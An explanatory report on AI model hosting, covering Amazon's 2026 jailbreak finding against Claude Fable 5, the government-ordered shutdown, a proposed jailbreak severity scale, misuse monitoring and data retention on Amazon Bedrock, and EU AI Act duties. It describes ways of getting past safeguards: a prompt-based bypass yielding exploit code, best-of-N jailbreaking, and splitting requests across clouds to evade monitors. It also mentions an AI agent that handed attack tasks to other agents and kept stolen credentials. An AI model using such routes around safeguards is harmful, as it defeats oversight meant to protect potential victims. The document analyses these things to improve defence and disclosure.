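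Three companies that decide which models businesses can easily buy could become private censors. A small developer might lose much of its market over a vague finding such as "less aligned", with no right of appeal. So far Microsoft has mostly avoided this by warning customers instead of refusing to list models. The developers also have other outlets, since xAI sells Grok directly and anyone can run DeepSeek's published weights. If hosts start refusing models, they could limit the danger by publishing their criteria and letting the developer answer the findings before they decide.

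Warnings work best for risks that the buyer can manage. A company warned that Grok tends to produce explicit text can add a filter or choose another model, and it has good reason to protect its own reputation. Warnings do much less to stop a customer who wants the dangerous output, for example to plan a cyberattack. The victims never agreed to that risk, so a host has a stronger case for restricting access or refusing to sell the model.

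## Amazon's report on Claude Fable 5 and the withdrawal of June 2026

In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way past the cybersecurity safeguards of Claude Fable 5, which AWS sold on Bedrock. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reported the finding to the US government. A day later, Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for all users worldwide for 19 days.

### The order and the shutdown

Fable 5 is the public, more heavily safeguarded version of Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) rates Mythos 5 as better than every other model, and all but the most skilled people, at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organizations use such models to find and fix software flaws. Amazon had belonged to the programme since April.

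| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| June 11 | Jassy describes the finding to White House officials and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department imposes export controls; Anthropic takes both models offline by about 10 p.m. Eastern time |
| June 26 | The government lets Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for some US organizations |
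| June 30 | The government lifts the controls |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns on Anthropic's own services, with the cloud platforms to follow |

The order required government approval before any foreign national could use either model. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) explains that the order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, because US export rules can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut out everyone. The Miami Herald's *Amazon CEO just made things uncomfortable for Anthropic* (2026) reports that banks and government agencies were among the customers that lost access. AWS runs its own copy of Claude on Bedrock, so it presumably had to carry out part of the shutdown itself.

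### How serious the finding was

Amazon's researchers used prompts that led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic gave the researchers' report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security and has advised the US government on export controls. In the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026), Moussouris says that the researchers used known vulnerabilities and code in which they had planted flaws, and that their report discussed no new flaws in real software. GeekWire quotes Andrew Morris, who founded the security company GreyNoise, as saying that the information was "still a long way from dangerous".

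Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model that Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

These results are good evidence that Amazon's examples gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about the technique itself. Known and planted flaws are a fairly easy test, and the known ones may have appeared in the other models' training data. The more important question is whether the same prompts would have worked on a difficult, undiscovered flaw that only a model like Mythos could find. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no unique Mythos-level capabilities, but describes no tests on harder flaws.

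Government officials were more worried about what the underlying model could do. They maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous capabilities. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that one official told the outlet no other model on the market posed the same threat. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a report by the news site Semafor that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with it.

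The two sides also disagree about the hours before the order. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. An official told Axios that the government spent hours on Friday trying to persuade the company. An Anthropic source said the company learned in a 1 p.m. call that it had 90 minutes to take the models down, but got no details of the threat. Relations were already bad because of a dispute over military use of Claude. The Decoder reported that Anthropic had released Fable 5 before the government could set up the security reviews planned in an executive order that month.

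Anthropic objected that a "narrow potential jailbreak" should not force a company to recall a model with hundreds of millions of users. It argued that applying this standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases. The argument is strong because nobody knows how to make a model immune to jailbreaks. But for the same reason, releasing a model with Mythos's abilities is safe only if its safeguards fail in minor ways, and in June the industry had no agreed method for telling a minor failure from a serious one.

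At the time, Amazon did not publicly confirm the tests or describe its conversations. A spokesperson said only that governments often ask large cloud providers for advice on security risks. Amazon gave its fullest explanation when Fable 5 returned, in AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*. Amy Herzog, AWS's chief information security officer, wrote that when AWS releases a model, it considers its responsibilities to its customers and to "the Internet and society as a whole". In Herzog's view, the most important purpose of the safeguards is to keep adversaries from doing deep vulnerability research before defenders have had a chance to protect their systems. Herzog did not discuss Amazon's report to the government.

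### Whether Amazon told Anthropic first

The published accounts conflict, and neither company appears to have settled the matter publicly. According to Herrera and Nolan, Amazon "promptly notified Anthropic". Jassy then mentioned the finding to White House officials during a June 11 call about another matter. They encouraged him to tell Bessent, and he did so that day, stressing that other companies' models were also a concern.

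The financial news site TheStreet reported the opposite in *Anthropic launches new safety classifier to block jailbreak technique Amazon flagged* (Miami Herald, 2026). It said Amazon's engineers gave their report to the Commerce Department on June 12 without going to Anthropic first. Axios reported that Amazon called officials on the evening of June 11 specifically to share its report, and that at least five other companies, which it did not name, also contacted the administration. According to Nolan, Politico quoted a source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

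Herrera and Nolan's version seems most likely. TheStreet gives no source for its claim and dates Amazon's first contact with the government a day later than the other accounts. Anthropic also knew enough about the technique on June 12 to argue that other models could do the same, even though its source said the government had provided no details, so someone else had probably shown it the evidence. But part of Herrera and Nolan's account comes from people familiar with Amazon, who may want Amazon to look responsible. And even if Amazon did tell Anthropic first, Anthropic had almost no time to fix the problem before the government knew, because Fable 5 had been public for only two days when Jassy spoke to Bessent.

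### The new classifier and its cost

Fable 5's main defence against misuse in cyberattacks is a set of classifiers. In a description published after the model's return, Anthropic sorts requests into four groups:

1. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware.
2. High-risk uses that also have legitimate purposes, such as developing exploits or finding vulnerabilities that other models cannot find.
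3. Low-risk uses, such as finding vulnerabilities that other models can find.
4. Harmless work, such as debugging.

The classifiers should block the first two groups. They also block much of the third and some of the fourth, because Anthropic sets them to stop requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this a "safety margin" and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Anthropic places Amazon's finding within this margin, where a bypass does little damage. That is reasonable for the vulnerabilities, since other models found them too. The exploit code is harder to classify, because Anthropic regards it as routine defensive work but also lists exploit development in its high-risk group.

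Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases. When it blocks a request, the user gets a notice and the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

A 99 percent block rate is less reassuring if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of getting through, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Real attempts are not independent, and Anthropic says that what gets through may be too vague to help an attacker. Retaining Fable 5 prompts for 30 days also allows reviewers to look for repeated attempts afterwards. The 99 percent figure covers only the technique that Amazon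 reported, so it does not show how well Fable 5 resists other jailbreaks.

Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, but gives no rate. If it wrongly stopped one more request in every 1,000, a company that sends 50,000 coding requests a day would have 50 more of them answered by the weaker model. Moussouris had warned in June that nobody could block this technique without making the model worse at finding bugs and testing patches. Bedrock customers are affected too, since Fable 5 came back to AWS with the stronger safeguards.

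### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The first full draft, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Graders score a jailbreak on four criteria and add the scores to find its level. The table applies the criteria to Amazon's finding. The right-hand column is an estimate based on the public descriptions, not an official rating.

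| Criterion | A high score means | Amazon's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The output helps even experts do something existing tools cannot | Zero, if Anthropic's tests are right |
| Breadth | The technique works on many targets or kinds of attack | Above zero, since it revealed several vulnerabilities |
| Ease of weaponization | An attacker needs little skill or effort to turn it into an attack | Probably not the highest score, since Moussouris described a process with several stages |
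| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find | Low if only Amazon knew it; high if, as Moussouris said, defenders would normally ask the same questions |

A zero for capability gain ends the scoring, so by Anthropic's evidence the finding is CJS-0, regardless of the other three rows. If the government was right that the technique gave access to abilities other models lack, capability gain would be above zero and the total could be considerably higher. The June 12 dispute is therefore about capability gain. The two sides could have used the scale to identify which tests to run, but resolving the dispute would still have required tests they both accepted.

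Graders may raise a jailbreak's level above the calculated one, for example if no fix is available soon, but they may not lower it. The lack of a fix would not have justified a higher level here, because Anthropic had a fix in less than three weeks.

Anthropic has an obvious interest in a scale on which the finding that took its best public model offline scores zero, but there is a good reason to measure capability gain against existing tools. Anthropic cites Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find it before anyone else would have been serious, but one that lets a model find it today is harmless, because every scanner detects it. The disadvantage is that the baseline depends on what other companies release. If one developer releases a capable model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of everyone else's models immediately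 look less severe, even though attackers as a whole have become more dangerous.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* traces the approach to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws. By November 2026, the work had moved to a wider group, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Meta and OpenAI as well as Amazon, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the forum had proposed a similar system, which rates jailbreaks on capability gains, scope and how easily an attacker can deploy them.

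### Amazon's conflicting interests

Amazon had several interests in Anthropic when it tested Fable 5. By June it had invested $13 billion and planned to invest up to $20 billion more. Fortune (2026) put the value of its stake at $74.2 billion on paper, based on a valuation of Anthropic that had since more than doubled. Anthropic is also a very large AWS customer. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion there through April 2036, and that the marketplaces of Amazon and other cloud providers together brought in 48 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026.

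These interests gave Amazon strong reasons to keep quiet. A shutdown would reduce the value of its investment and stop its sales of Fable 5, and AWS confirmed that the cutoff affected it too. Amazon also had reasons to speak up. It competes with Anthropic through its Nova models, and it operates a large part of the internet's infrastructure, which makes it a likely target for anyone who uses AI to find vulnerabilities. It knew what the technology could do because AWS had used an earlier Mythos model to find weaknesses in its critical code.

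No public evidence shows that Amazon acted to hurt a competitor. Amazon had more to lose than to gain, and Jassy reportedly told Bessent that the concern extended to other companies' models. But outsiders cannot verify Amazon's motive. The same report would look more suspicious if it came from a host that had invested nothing in the developer and sold a rival model. The Miami Herald article on Jassy's call points out that cloud providers gain a new kind of leverage over AI developers if a conversation with the Treasury Secretary can lead to export controls.

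Owning shares gives Amazon little formal control over Anthropic's safety decisions. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Amazon has capped its stake at 12 percent. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of non-voting shares held mainly by "strategic business partners". Amazon's practical power comes from hosting. It can test the model on its own platform, decide whether to sell it there, and raise concerns with officials who might not listen to an independent researcher.

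### What a disclosure rule would have to settle

Software companies settled similar conflicts decades ago through coordinated disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw reports it to the company privately and agrees to keep it secret for a limited time, often a few months, while the company prepares a fix. The researcher can then publish. Since 1988, the CERT Coordination Center has acted as an intermediary, which is especially useful when one flaw affects several companies' products.

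Jailbreaks have no equivalent system. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) found that only OpenAI and Anthropic among the leading developers offered any concrete way to report them. Both run programmes for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but participants must sign agreements not to tell anyone else without permission. After the Fable 5 shutdown, Anthropic opened a separate channel for cyber jailbreaks that requires no secrecy agreement and lets researchers warn other affected developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure rather than to the size of the risk.

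A rule for hosts would first have to specify whom to notify. The developer is the obvious choice because it can usually write the fix, but other companies may need to know too, because Google and Microsoft also hosted Fable 5 and a jailbreak may work on other developers' models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would notify affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time. In June, this would have helped by giving Anthropic and the Commerce Department the same evidence from the start, regardless of whom Amazon called first.

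Timing is harder to settle. An embargo of several months makes sense when thousands of customers have to install a patch themselves. A developer can update a hosted model much faster, although on Bedrock it needs AWS to install the change. Attackers can also try a jailbreak on a public model immediately. Deadlines could depend on a severity rating, so that the government hears about a critical finding at once and the developer gets a few weeks to deal with a minor one. Someone other than the developer would have to assign the rating, since developers have an incentive to rate jailbreaks of their own models too low. A host that sells competing models may have an incentive to rate them too high. CAISI could assign the ratings, as it has already tested Fable 5's safeguards.

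AWS could probably have paused Fable 5 on Bedrock by itself, since its terms allow short notice in an emergency, but attackers could still have used the model elsewhere. Only Anthropic or a government order could stop it everywhere. There were less drastic options than a full shutdown, such as sending all cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 until the new classifier was ready. A sensible rule would let a host pause a model on its own platform, leave a worldwide withdrawal to the developer in most cases, and require a government that orders one to show the developer its evidence. It should also state in advance what the developer has to demonstrate before the model can return. Anthropic had to negotiate those conditions for more than two weeks while its customers waited.

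## Who monitors customers' use of Claude Fable 5 on Amazon Bedrock

Classifiers check requests to Claude Fable 5 as they arrive, but Anthropic also requires someone to review weeks of traffic for misuse that no single request reveals. This review requires a stored copy of customers' prompts and the model's responses. In June 2026, Bedrock customers had to agree that Anthropic could receive that copy. From September, AWS kept it and did any human review itself. In November, some customers got the option to store the copy and investigate alerts themselves.

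### The terms at launch

AWS set out the original terms in its launch post of June 9. Customers had to switch on a setting called provider_data_share before they could call Fable 5. Anthropic required human review and the retention of all prompts and answers for 30 days. AWS warned that the data "will leave AWS's data and security boundary".

This was a sharp change for Bedrock, which had kept customers' text from the companies that developed its models. Securosis, a security research firm, argued that this neutrality was Bedrock's entire value, and that without it Bedrock was "first-party Anthropic, with fewer features". InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* collected similar reactions. A German user called the terms a deal breaker. Another user's company handled health data and had the contract with AWS that US privacy law requires, but no such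 contract with Anthropic.

Anthropic, however, wrote in *Data retention practices for Covered Models* that the data Bedrock customers have to retain "stays in AWS". Covered Models are those it considers capable enough to need extra safeguards, including Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Securosis suggested that both accounts could be true if the text sat on AWS's servers while Anthropic's classifiers and a few approved reviewers read it there. Even then, a bank would still have to update its contracts and records, because Anthropic would be a sub-processor, a further company with access to the bank's data.

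Securosis also objected that AWS gave no warning. The setting went live with the models, and anyone with the right kind of key could change it for a whole account with one command. An AWS control let organizations block the change, but Securosis found that AWS published the instructions for it only after the launch. Existing security tools could also miss the change, because AWS logged it under a different source from ordinary Bedrock activity. Three days later the US government's order took Fable 5 offline, so few customers can have sent it much data under these terms before the summer.

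### The change in September

AWS introduced a replacement setting, aws_review, with Fable 5.1 on September 1. AWS said that under this setting it keeps prompts and answers inside its own boundary, Amazon staff do the reviewing, and Anthropic receives nothing. On September 2, *Change record* (2026) from ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, noted that AWS had removed from its contract the customer's consent to transfer content to Anthropic for abuse detection. In its weekly news post of September 7, AWS (2026) called provider_data_share a legacy mode.

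AWS did not explain the change in either announcement, but the most likely reason is that customers objected. On September 1, Anthropic announced a further concession in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* and acknowledged that many enterprises, especially in regulated industries, had found it difficult to use models with data retention. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* also quotes Anthropic on addressing customers' feedback about "price, data retention, and safeguards".

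The practical effect of the change is less clear. According to AWS's *Data retention*, a page in the Bedrock manual, sharing content with developers "is not supported today", even for customers who still have the old setting. AWS does not say on that page whether it sent Anthropic any prompts before September. If Anthropic's description was right from the start, the text never left AWS, and the change mainly affected who was allowed to read it.

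The current rules also leave it unclear when humans may review customers' content. AWS's abuse-detection page limits possible review to traffic that a classifier has flagged, but in its data retention manual AWS reserves the right to review Fable 5 content "on any request". A cautious customer would plan for the broader rule. AWS also says it keeps the text for "up to" 30 days, but Anthropic's policy requires "at least" 30.

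### The four retention modes

A customer's retention mode states what the customer allows. The four modes run from the least permissive to the most:

none < default < aws_review < provider_data_share

| Mode | What the customer allows |
|---|---|
| none | No storage once Bedrock has replied |
| default | Whatever storage the model's own policy requires; AWS may keep text to detect abuse, but the developer does not receive it |
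| aws_review | Storage by AWS and human review by its staff |
| provider_data_share (legacy) | Sharing with the developer, which Bedrock does not currently support |

Each model has a minimum mode. Bedrock accepts a request if the customer's mode is at or above that minimum, and otherwise blocks it and returns an error. The model's own rule determines what happens to the text, so a permissive mode does not make AWS store everything.

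Customers can set a mode for a whole account or for one project within it. They can also choose "inherit", which leaves the decision to the next level up. Bedrock checks the project, then the account, then the model's default, and uses the first setting other than "inherit". Each setting applies to only one AWS region.

Suppose a bank has set its account to `none`, and its security team has a project that uses both Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. The minimum for Fable 5 is `aws_review`, and the minimum for Opus 4.8 is `none`.

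| Project's setting | Mode that applies | Request to Fable 5 | Request to Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| inherit | none, from the account | Blocked | Answered; nothing stored |
| default | default | Blocked | Answered; nothing stored |
| aws_review | aws_review | Answered; stored for up to 30 days | Answered; nothing stored |
| provider_data_share | provider_data_share | Answered; stored for up to 30 days | Answered; nothing stored |

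With aws_review, the team can therefore send the same confidential document to both models, and AWS will keep only the copy sent to Fable 5. Storage depends on the model as well as the setting, so a programmer who changes one line of code to call Fable 5 also changes what AWS stores. When Fable 5's safeguards redirect a request to Opus 4.8, AWS presumably still stores it, because the customer sent it to Fable 5.

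The bank can contain the risk by keeping Fable 5 in a separate project, but only one of Bedrock's two endpoints, bedrock-mantle, supports projects. On the other, bedrock-runtime, the mode applies to the whole account in that region. The bank can also forbid its staff to choose any mode except "none", or allow storage but forbid human review. Either rule makes Fable 5 unavailable. If customers let Bedrock route requests between regions, AWS stores the text in the region that processed the request, which may not be the one they called.

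### Why checking one request at a time is not enough

Anthropic justifies retaining data by pointing to attacks that can be detected only by comparing requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping one gets through. An espionage or extortion campaign may divide its work into small tasks that each look like ordinary programming. A thief using a company's stolen key also sends requests that look normal individually. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites an operation from Anthropic's September threat report that targeted about 50 organizations. In that operation, an AI agent passed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

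A simple calculation shows how weak signals can add up. Assume that one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, and that attackers send requests of a certain kind 1.2 times as often as ordinary customers do. If the requests are independent pieces of evidence, then after *n* of them the odds that an account belongs to an attacker are about

odds = 1.2ⁿ / 10,000

After one request, the probability that the account is misusing the model is about 0.012 percent, so blocking it would be unjustified. After 60 requests, the probability is about 85 percent. These numbers are invented, and real requests are not independent, but a monitor that keeps no record of earlier requests can only ever judge an account on a single request.

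This argument does not quite prove that anyone has to store the text, because a host could catch some of the same attackers by keeping a running risk score for each account and deleting the prompts. But a score reflects only what the classifier was designed to detect at the time. If investigators discover a new kind of attack, they need the old prompts to find out who else has used it. They also need the text to tell a real attack from a false alarm.

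The length of the period, 30 days, is harder to defend. Best-of-N attacks can happen within minutes, while an espionage campaign can last for months. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that Anthropic says only that it needs a "meaningful period of time" and doesn't argue for 30 days specifically. An attacker who knows the period can also spread an attack over a longer time.

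Regulated customers object more to who does the monitoring than to the monitoring itself. Law firms hold privileged documents, banks hold information that could move markets, and drug companies hold safety reports on patients. Rules and contracts limit who may see such material. The customers' own staff already have the training and clearance to read it, but engineers at AWS or Anthropic usually do not. Thieves could also steal any stored copy, and courts could demand it. Securosis worried in particular about the CLOUD Act, an American law on access to data held by US companies. Moving the text from Anthropic to AWS does little to address that concern, because AWS is also an American company.

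### Other models and other clouds

AWS applies a milder rule to OpenAI's closed models on Bedrock. It keeps traffic only if a classifier has flagged it, stores it for up to 30 days, and uses it for automated abuse detection. Its abuse-detection page mentions human review for Fable 5 but not for these OpenAI models. Eligible customers can ask for zero data retention. The rule doesn't apply to OpenAI's open-weight models, including gpt-oss-120b.

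Keeping only flagged traffic protects far more of the customers' text, but it relies on the classifier detecting something suspicious in a single request. If the classifier flagged two of the 60 requests in the example above, AWS could examine only those two. The rule suits misuse that is recognizable at once, such as a request for ransomware, but is a poor way to find an attack made up of harmless-looking steps.

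Google requires Fable 5 customers to share their text with Anthropic, much like the early arrangement on Bedrock. The descriptions conflict here too, because Anthropic's policy says that the retained data stays in Google's cloud. Securosis's explanation for AWS, that Anthropic reads the data where it is, could also apply here. Google's 90-day logging of suspicious prompts to its own Gemini models lasts longer than the retention for Fable 5 but covers much less traffic.

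Anthropic runs Claude on Microsoft Foundry, so it also monitors customers' use there. By default, its staff cannot read retained conversations, but a small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag. A tamper-proof log records each access. Anthropic applies the same controls to Claude Platform on AWS. Foundry customers have less flexibility than Bedrock customers because the retention setting covers a whole Azure subscription. A company with zero data retention has to create a second subscription to use Fable 5.

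Different companies may monitor customers who use the same model through different clouds. An attacker could exploit this by splitting requests between clouds. If half of the 60 requests went to Bedrock and half to Foundry, AWS and Anthropic would each see 30 and put the probability of an attack at only about 2 percent. Sharing account-level warnings could help the companies detect some of these attacks without sharing any prompts. But if the attacker had registered under different names, someone would have to compare the text of the requests.

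### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on September 1 in response to its regulated customers. *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* (Popular AI, 2026) had relayed a Reuters report of the plan in August. Anthropic developed EFS with more than 100 customers, including large US banks. Help Net Security cautions that these customers were a self-selected group of big buyers, not a survey of the market.

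With EFS, the stored prompts and answers go into the customer's own cloud account, where the customer controls the encryption keys and access rules, and no employee of Anthropic or the cloud provider can read them. An automated system scans a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, or the use of stolen credentials. It can also catch an AI agent that goes beyond its instructions, for example by exploiting a flaw to get into a database. When the system finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case" for the customer's security team to investigate. The case contains no prompts or answers, so the team has to look those up in the customer's storage.

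Which company runs the automated monitoring system depends on the platform. Wells Fargo's security chief, Munish Kumar Sharma, said the bank keeps custody of its data "while Anthropic operates the detection". That description fits customers who buy from Anthropic. On Bedrock and Google's platform, Pogorelec reports, the cloud provider operates the safeguards and all the data stays in the provider's environment. A Bedrock customer with EFS therefore relies on AWS to run a system that Anthropic designed with its cloud partners, but must judge the results itself.

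*Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported on November 23 that enterprise customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. By November 25, EFS was in public beta on Anthropic's own platform, Claude Platform on AWS, Bedrock and Google's platform, with Foundry still to come. Customers have to qualify for it. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but customers pay their cloud provider for storage and for reading the data.

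Until they move to EFS, eligible customers can use the Fable models without data retention. AWS offers this exemption on Bedrock until December 31, 2026, for internal use only. After that date, AWS will store all of their Fable traffic for up to 30 days, though EFS should let them keep the data in their own storage. In *Covered Models*, Anthropic reserves the right to withdraw the exemption earlier, including in response to misuse. Anthropic's real-time classifiers still check every request.

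The exemption is awkward for Anthropic's case for retention. Since September, some of the largest companies in the world have been able to use Anthropic's most capable public models without the monitoring over time that it calls necessary. A reasonable defence is that a large bank is a known customer with its own security staff and is unlikely to attack anyone deliberately. But a bank's credentials are worth stealing, and Anthropic itself gives the theft of enterprise credentials as a main reason for monitoring. Anthropic seems to have accepted a few months of extra risk to keep these customers.

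Anthropic and AWS also use the term "zero data retention" more loosely for EFS. Neither company keeps the text, but a copy still exists, and the customer now has to protect it. Popular AI made this distinction before the launch. A bank that already stores its employees' emails can manage one more archive, but a company that chose zero retention to avoid having a record of certain conversations would still have one.

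Amazon announced on December 2, in *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026), that regulated customers can run Claude in their own data centres, on machines that AWS supplies. Any monitoring there would depend even more on the customer's cooperation.

### What each arrangement gives up

| Arrangement | Who can detect misuse spread over many requests | Who can act on it | What is lost |
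|---|---|---|---|
| No storage (Opus 4.8 on Bedrock) | The customer, if it keeps its own logs | The customer; AWS if a real-time check or an outside report alerts it | Any later search by the host or developer |
| Storage of flagged traffic (OpenAI's closed models on Bedrock) | AWS, among the flagged requests | AWS and the customer | Attacks made up of harmless-looking requests |
| Storage and review by AWS (Fable 5 on Bedrock) | AWS | AWS and the customer | The customer's sole control of its text; Anthropic's view of the traffic |
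| Storage and review by Anthropic (Fable 5 on Foundry) | Anthropic | Anthropic and the customer | The separation between the customer's data and the developer |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on Bedrock | An automated system that AWS runs | The customer first | Review by anyone outside the customer's organization |

Review by AWS makes sense for most Bedrock customers. AWS already runs the servers, knows who pays for each account, and can ask a customer to explain suspicious activity or suspend its access. AWS review also keeps customers' text away from a company that many of them had not agreed to trust. It is also consistent with CoSAI's framework, under which the company that serves a model should monitor its outputs.

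The disadvantage is that AWS's reviewers probably know less than Anthropic's about how people misuse Claude. Anthropic sees attacks on its own services and can compare them with earlier ones, but it cannot search Bedrock's traffic for the same patterns, so it has to tell AWS what to look for. When AWS finds a new kind of attack, Anthropic may need to know about it to improve its classifiers, and AWS would have to describe the attack without handing over the customer's text. Neither company has published an account of how they do this.

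EFS is a better fit for customers who cannot let outsiders read their data, but it requires more work from them. If the automated system wrongly flagged one session in 10,000, a company with 200,000 sessions a day would have to investigate 20 false alarms daily. A large bank has a team for this, but smaller companies may not, and the alerts only help if someone reads them.

Sending the alerts to the customer also assumes that the customer is the victim, as it is when someone steals its key or its own agent misbehaves. But the people misusing the model may run the company or work on the security team that receives the alerts. Restricting EFS to eligible organizations makes this less likely but cannot rule out a dishonest employee. The people an attack would harm are usually outside the company and have no way of knowing about the alerts.

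Anthropic's announcement sets no deadline for investigating a flag and does not require customers to report confirmed misuse. Both would be easy to add. If a serious case stayed open for more than, say, three days, the system could send AWS a notice with the account's name, the type of misuse and its severity, but nothing from the conversation. AWS could then use its existing power to demand an explanation and to suspend the account if none came.

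## The EU AI Act and product liability for hosted models

Two EU laws apply most directly to hosted models. The AI Act regulates the companies that build and sell AI, and public authorities enforce it. Product liability law lets injured people claim compensation in court, and a new directive extends it to software from December 9, 2026. A cloud provider that hosts another company's model has very few duties under the AI Act, but it may face much more risk under the new directive.

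### Who counts as a provider

The AI Act has special rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train and can generate language, or images or video from text.

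The duties fall on the model's "provider", which in the Act usually means the developer, not the cloud provider. A provider develops a model, or has another company develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. Placing a model on the market means supplying it there for the first time as part of a commercial activity, even free of charge. Under the guidelines, a model can be placed on the market through a cloud computing service, and a developer becomes the provider when it first supplies its model to another company in the EU. Anthropic is therefore the provider of Claude on Bedrock, although AWS runs the model there. The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, but they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

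The Act's definitions strongly suggest that a host such as AWS, which offers models through an API, is not a "distributor". A distributor is a company in the supply chain, other than the provider or importer, that makes an AI system available in the EU. This definition mentions only systems, while the definitions of "provider" and "placing on the market" mention both systems and models. A model becomes part of a system only when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* gives the example of a user-facing application that integrates a model.

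A court could still regard a service such as Bedrock as an AI system, because it includes more than a bare model. It also offers filters, other tools and an online playground where people can chat with models. Even then, the host would have few obligations, because a distributor's duties apply only to high-risk systems, such as those that assess people's credit, and mainly involve checking that the paperwork is in order. The Act therefore gives regulators far less power over a host than the EU's financial rules on critical suppliers do.

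### Duties that need the host's help

Every provider must supply documentation of its model's abilities, limits and technical requirements to companies that build on the model. It must also adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data and keep detailed records for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models. The Act presumes a model is in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer of such a model must evaluate it, including through adversarial testing, and reduce the risks it poses. The developer must also report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack, though for Claude on Bedrock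 that infrastructure belongs to AWS.

| Developer's duty | What the developer can do alone | What it needs from the host |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation for companies that build on the model | Describe the model and its correct settings | The settings and limits the host has chosen |
| Evaluation | Test its own copy | Tests of the model as the host serves it |
| Incident reporting | Investigate its own service and outside complaints | Notice of incidents in traffic that it cannot see |
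| Security | Protect its own copies of the weights | Protection of the copies and servers the host controls |

The Act's rules on general-purpose models do not require the host to provide any of this, so the developer has to secure it by contract.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, encourages cooperation but does not bind hosts either. It states that a model's risks depend partly on the software around it and the computing resources it runs on, which would include a host's serving stack. It also calls on developers to make it easier for customers and other outsiders to report serious incidents. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have signed the Code as developers, so Amazon, for example, has committed to these measures for its own models but not to helping Anthropic with Claude.

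The Code gives a developer two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Each period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved. If AWS learned of a death connected with Claude on Bedrock and took three weeks to tell Anthropic, Anthropic could still report it on time.

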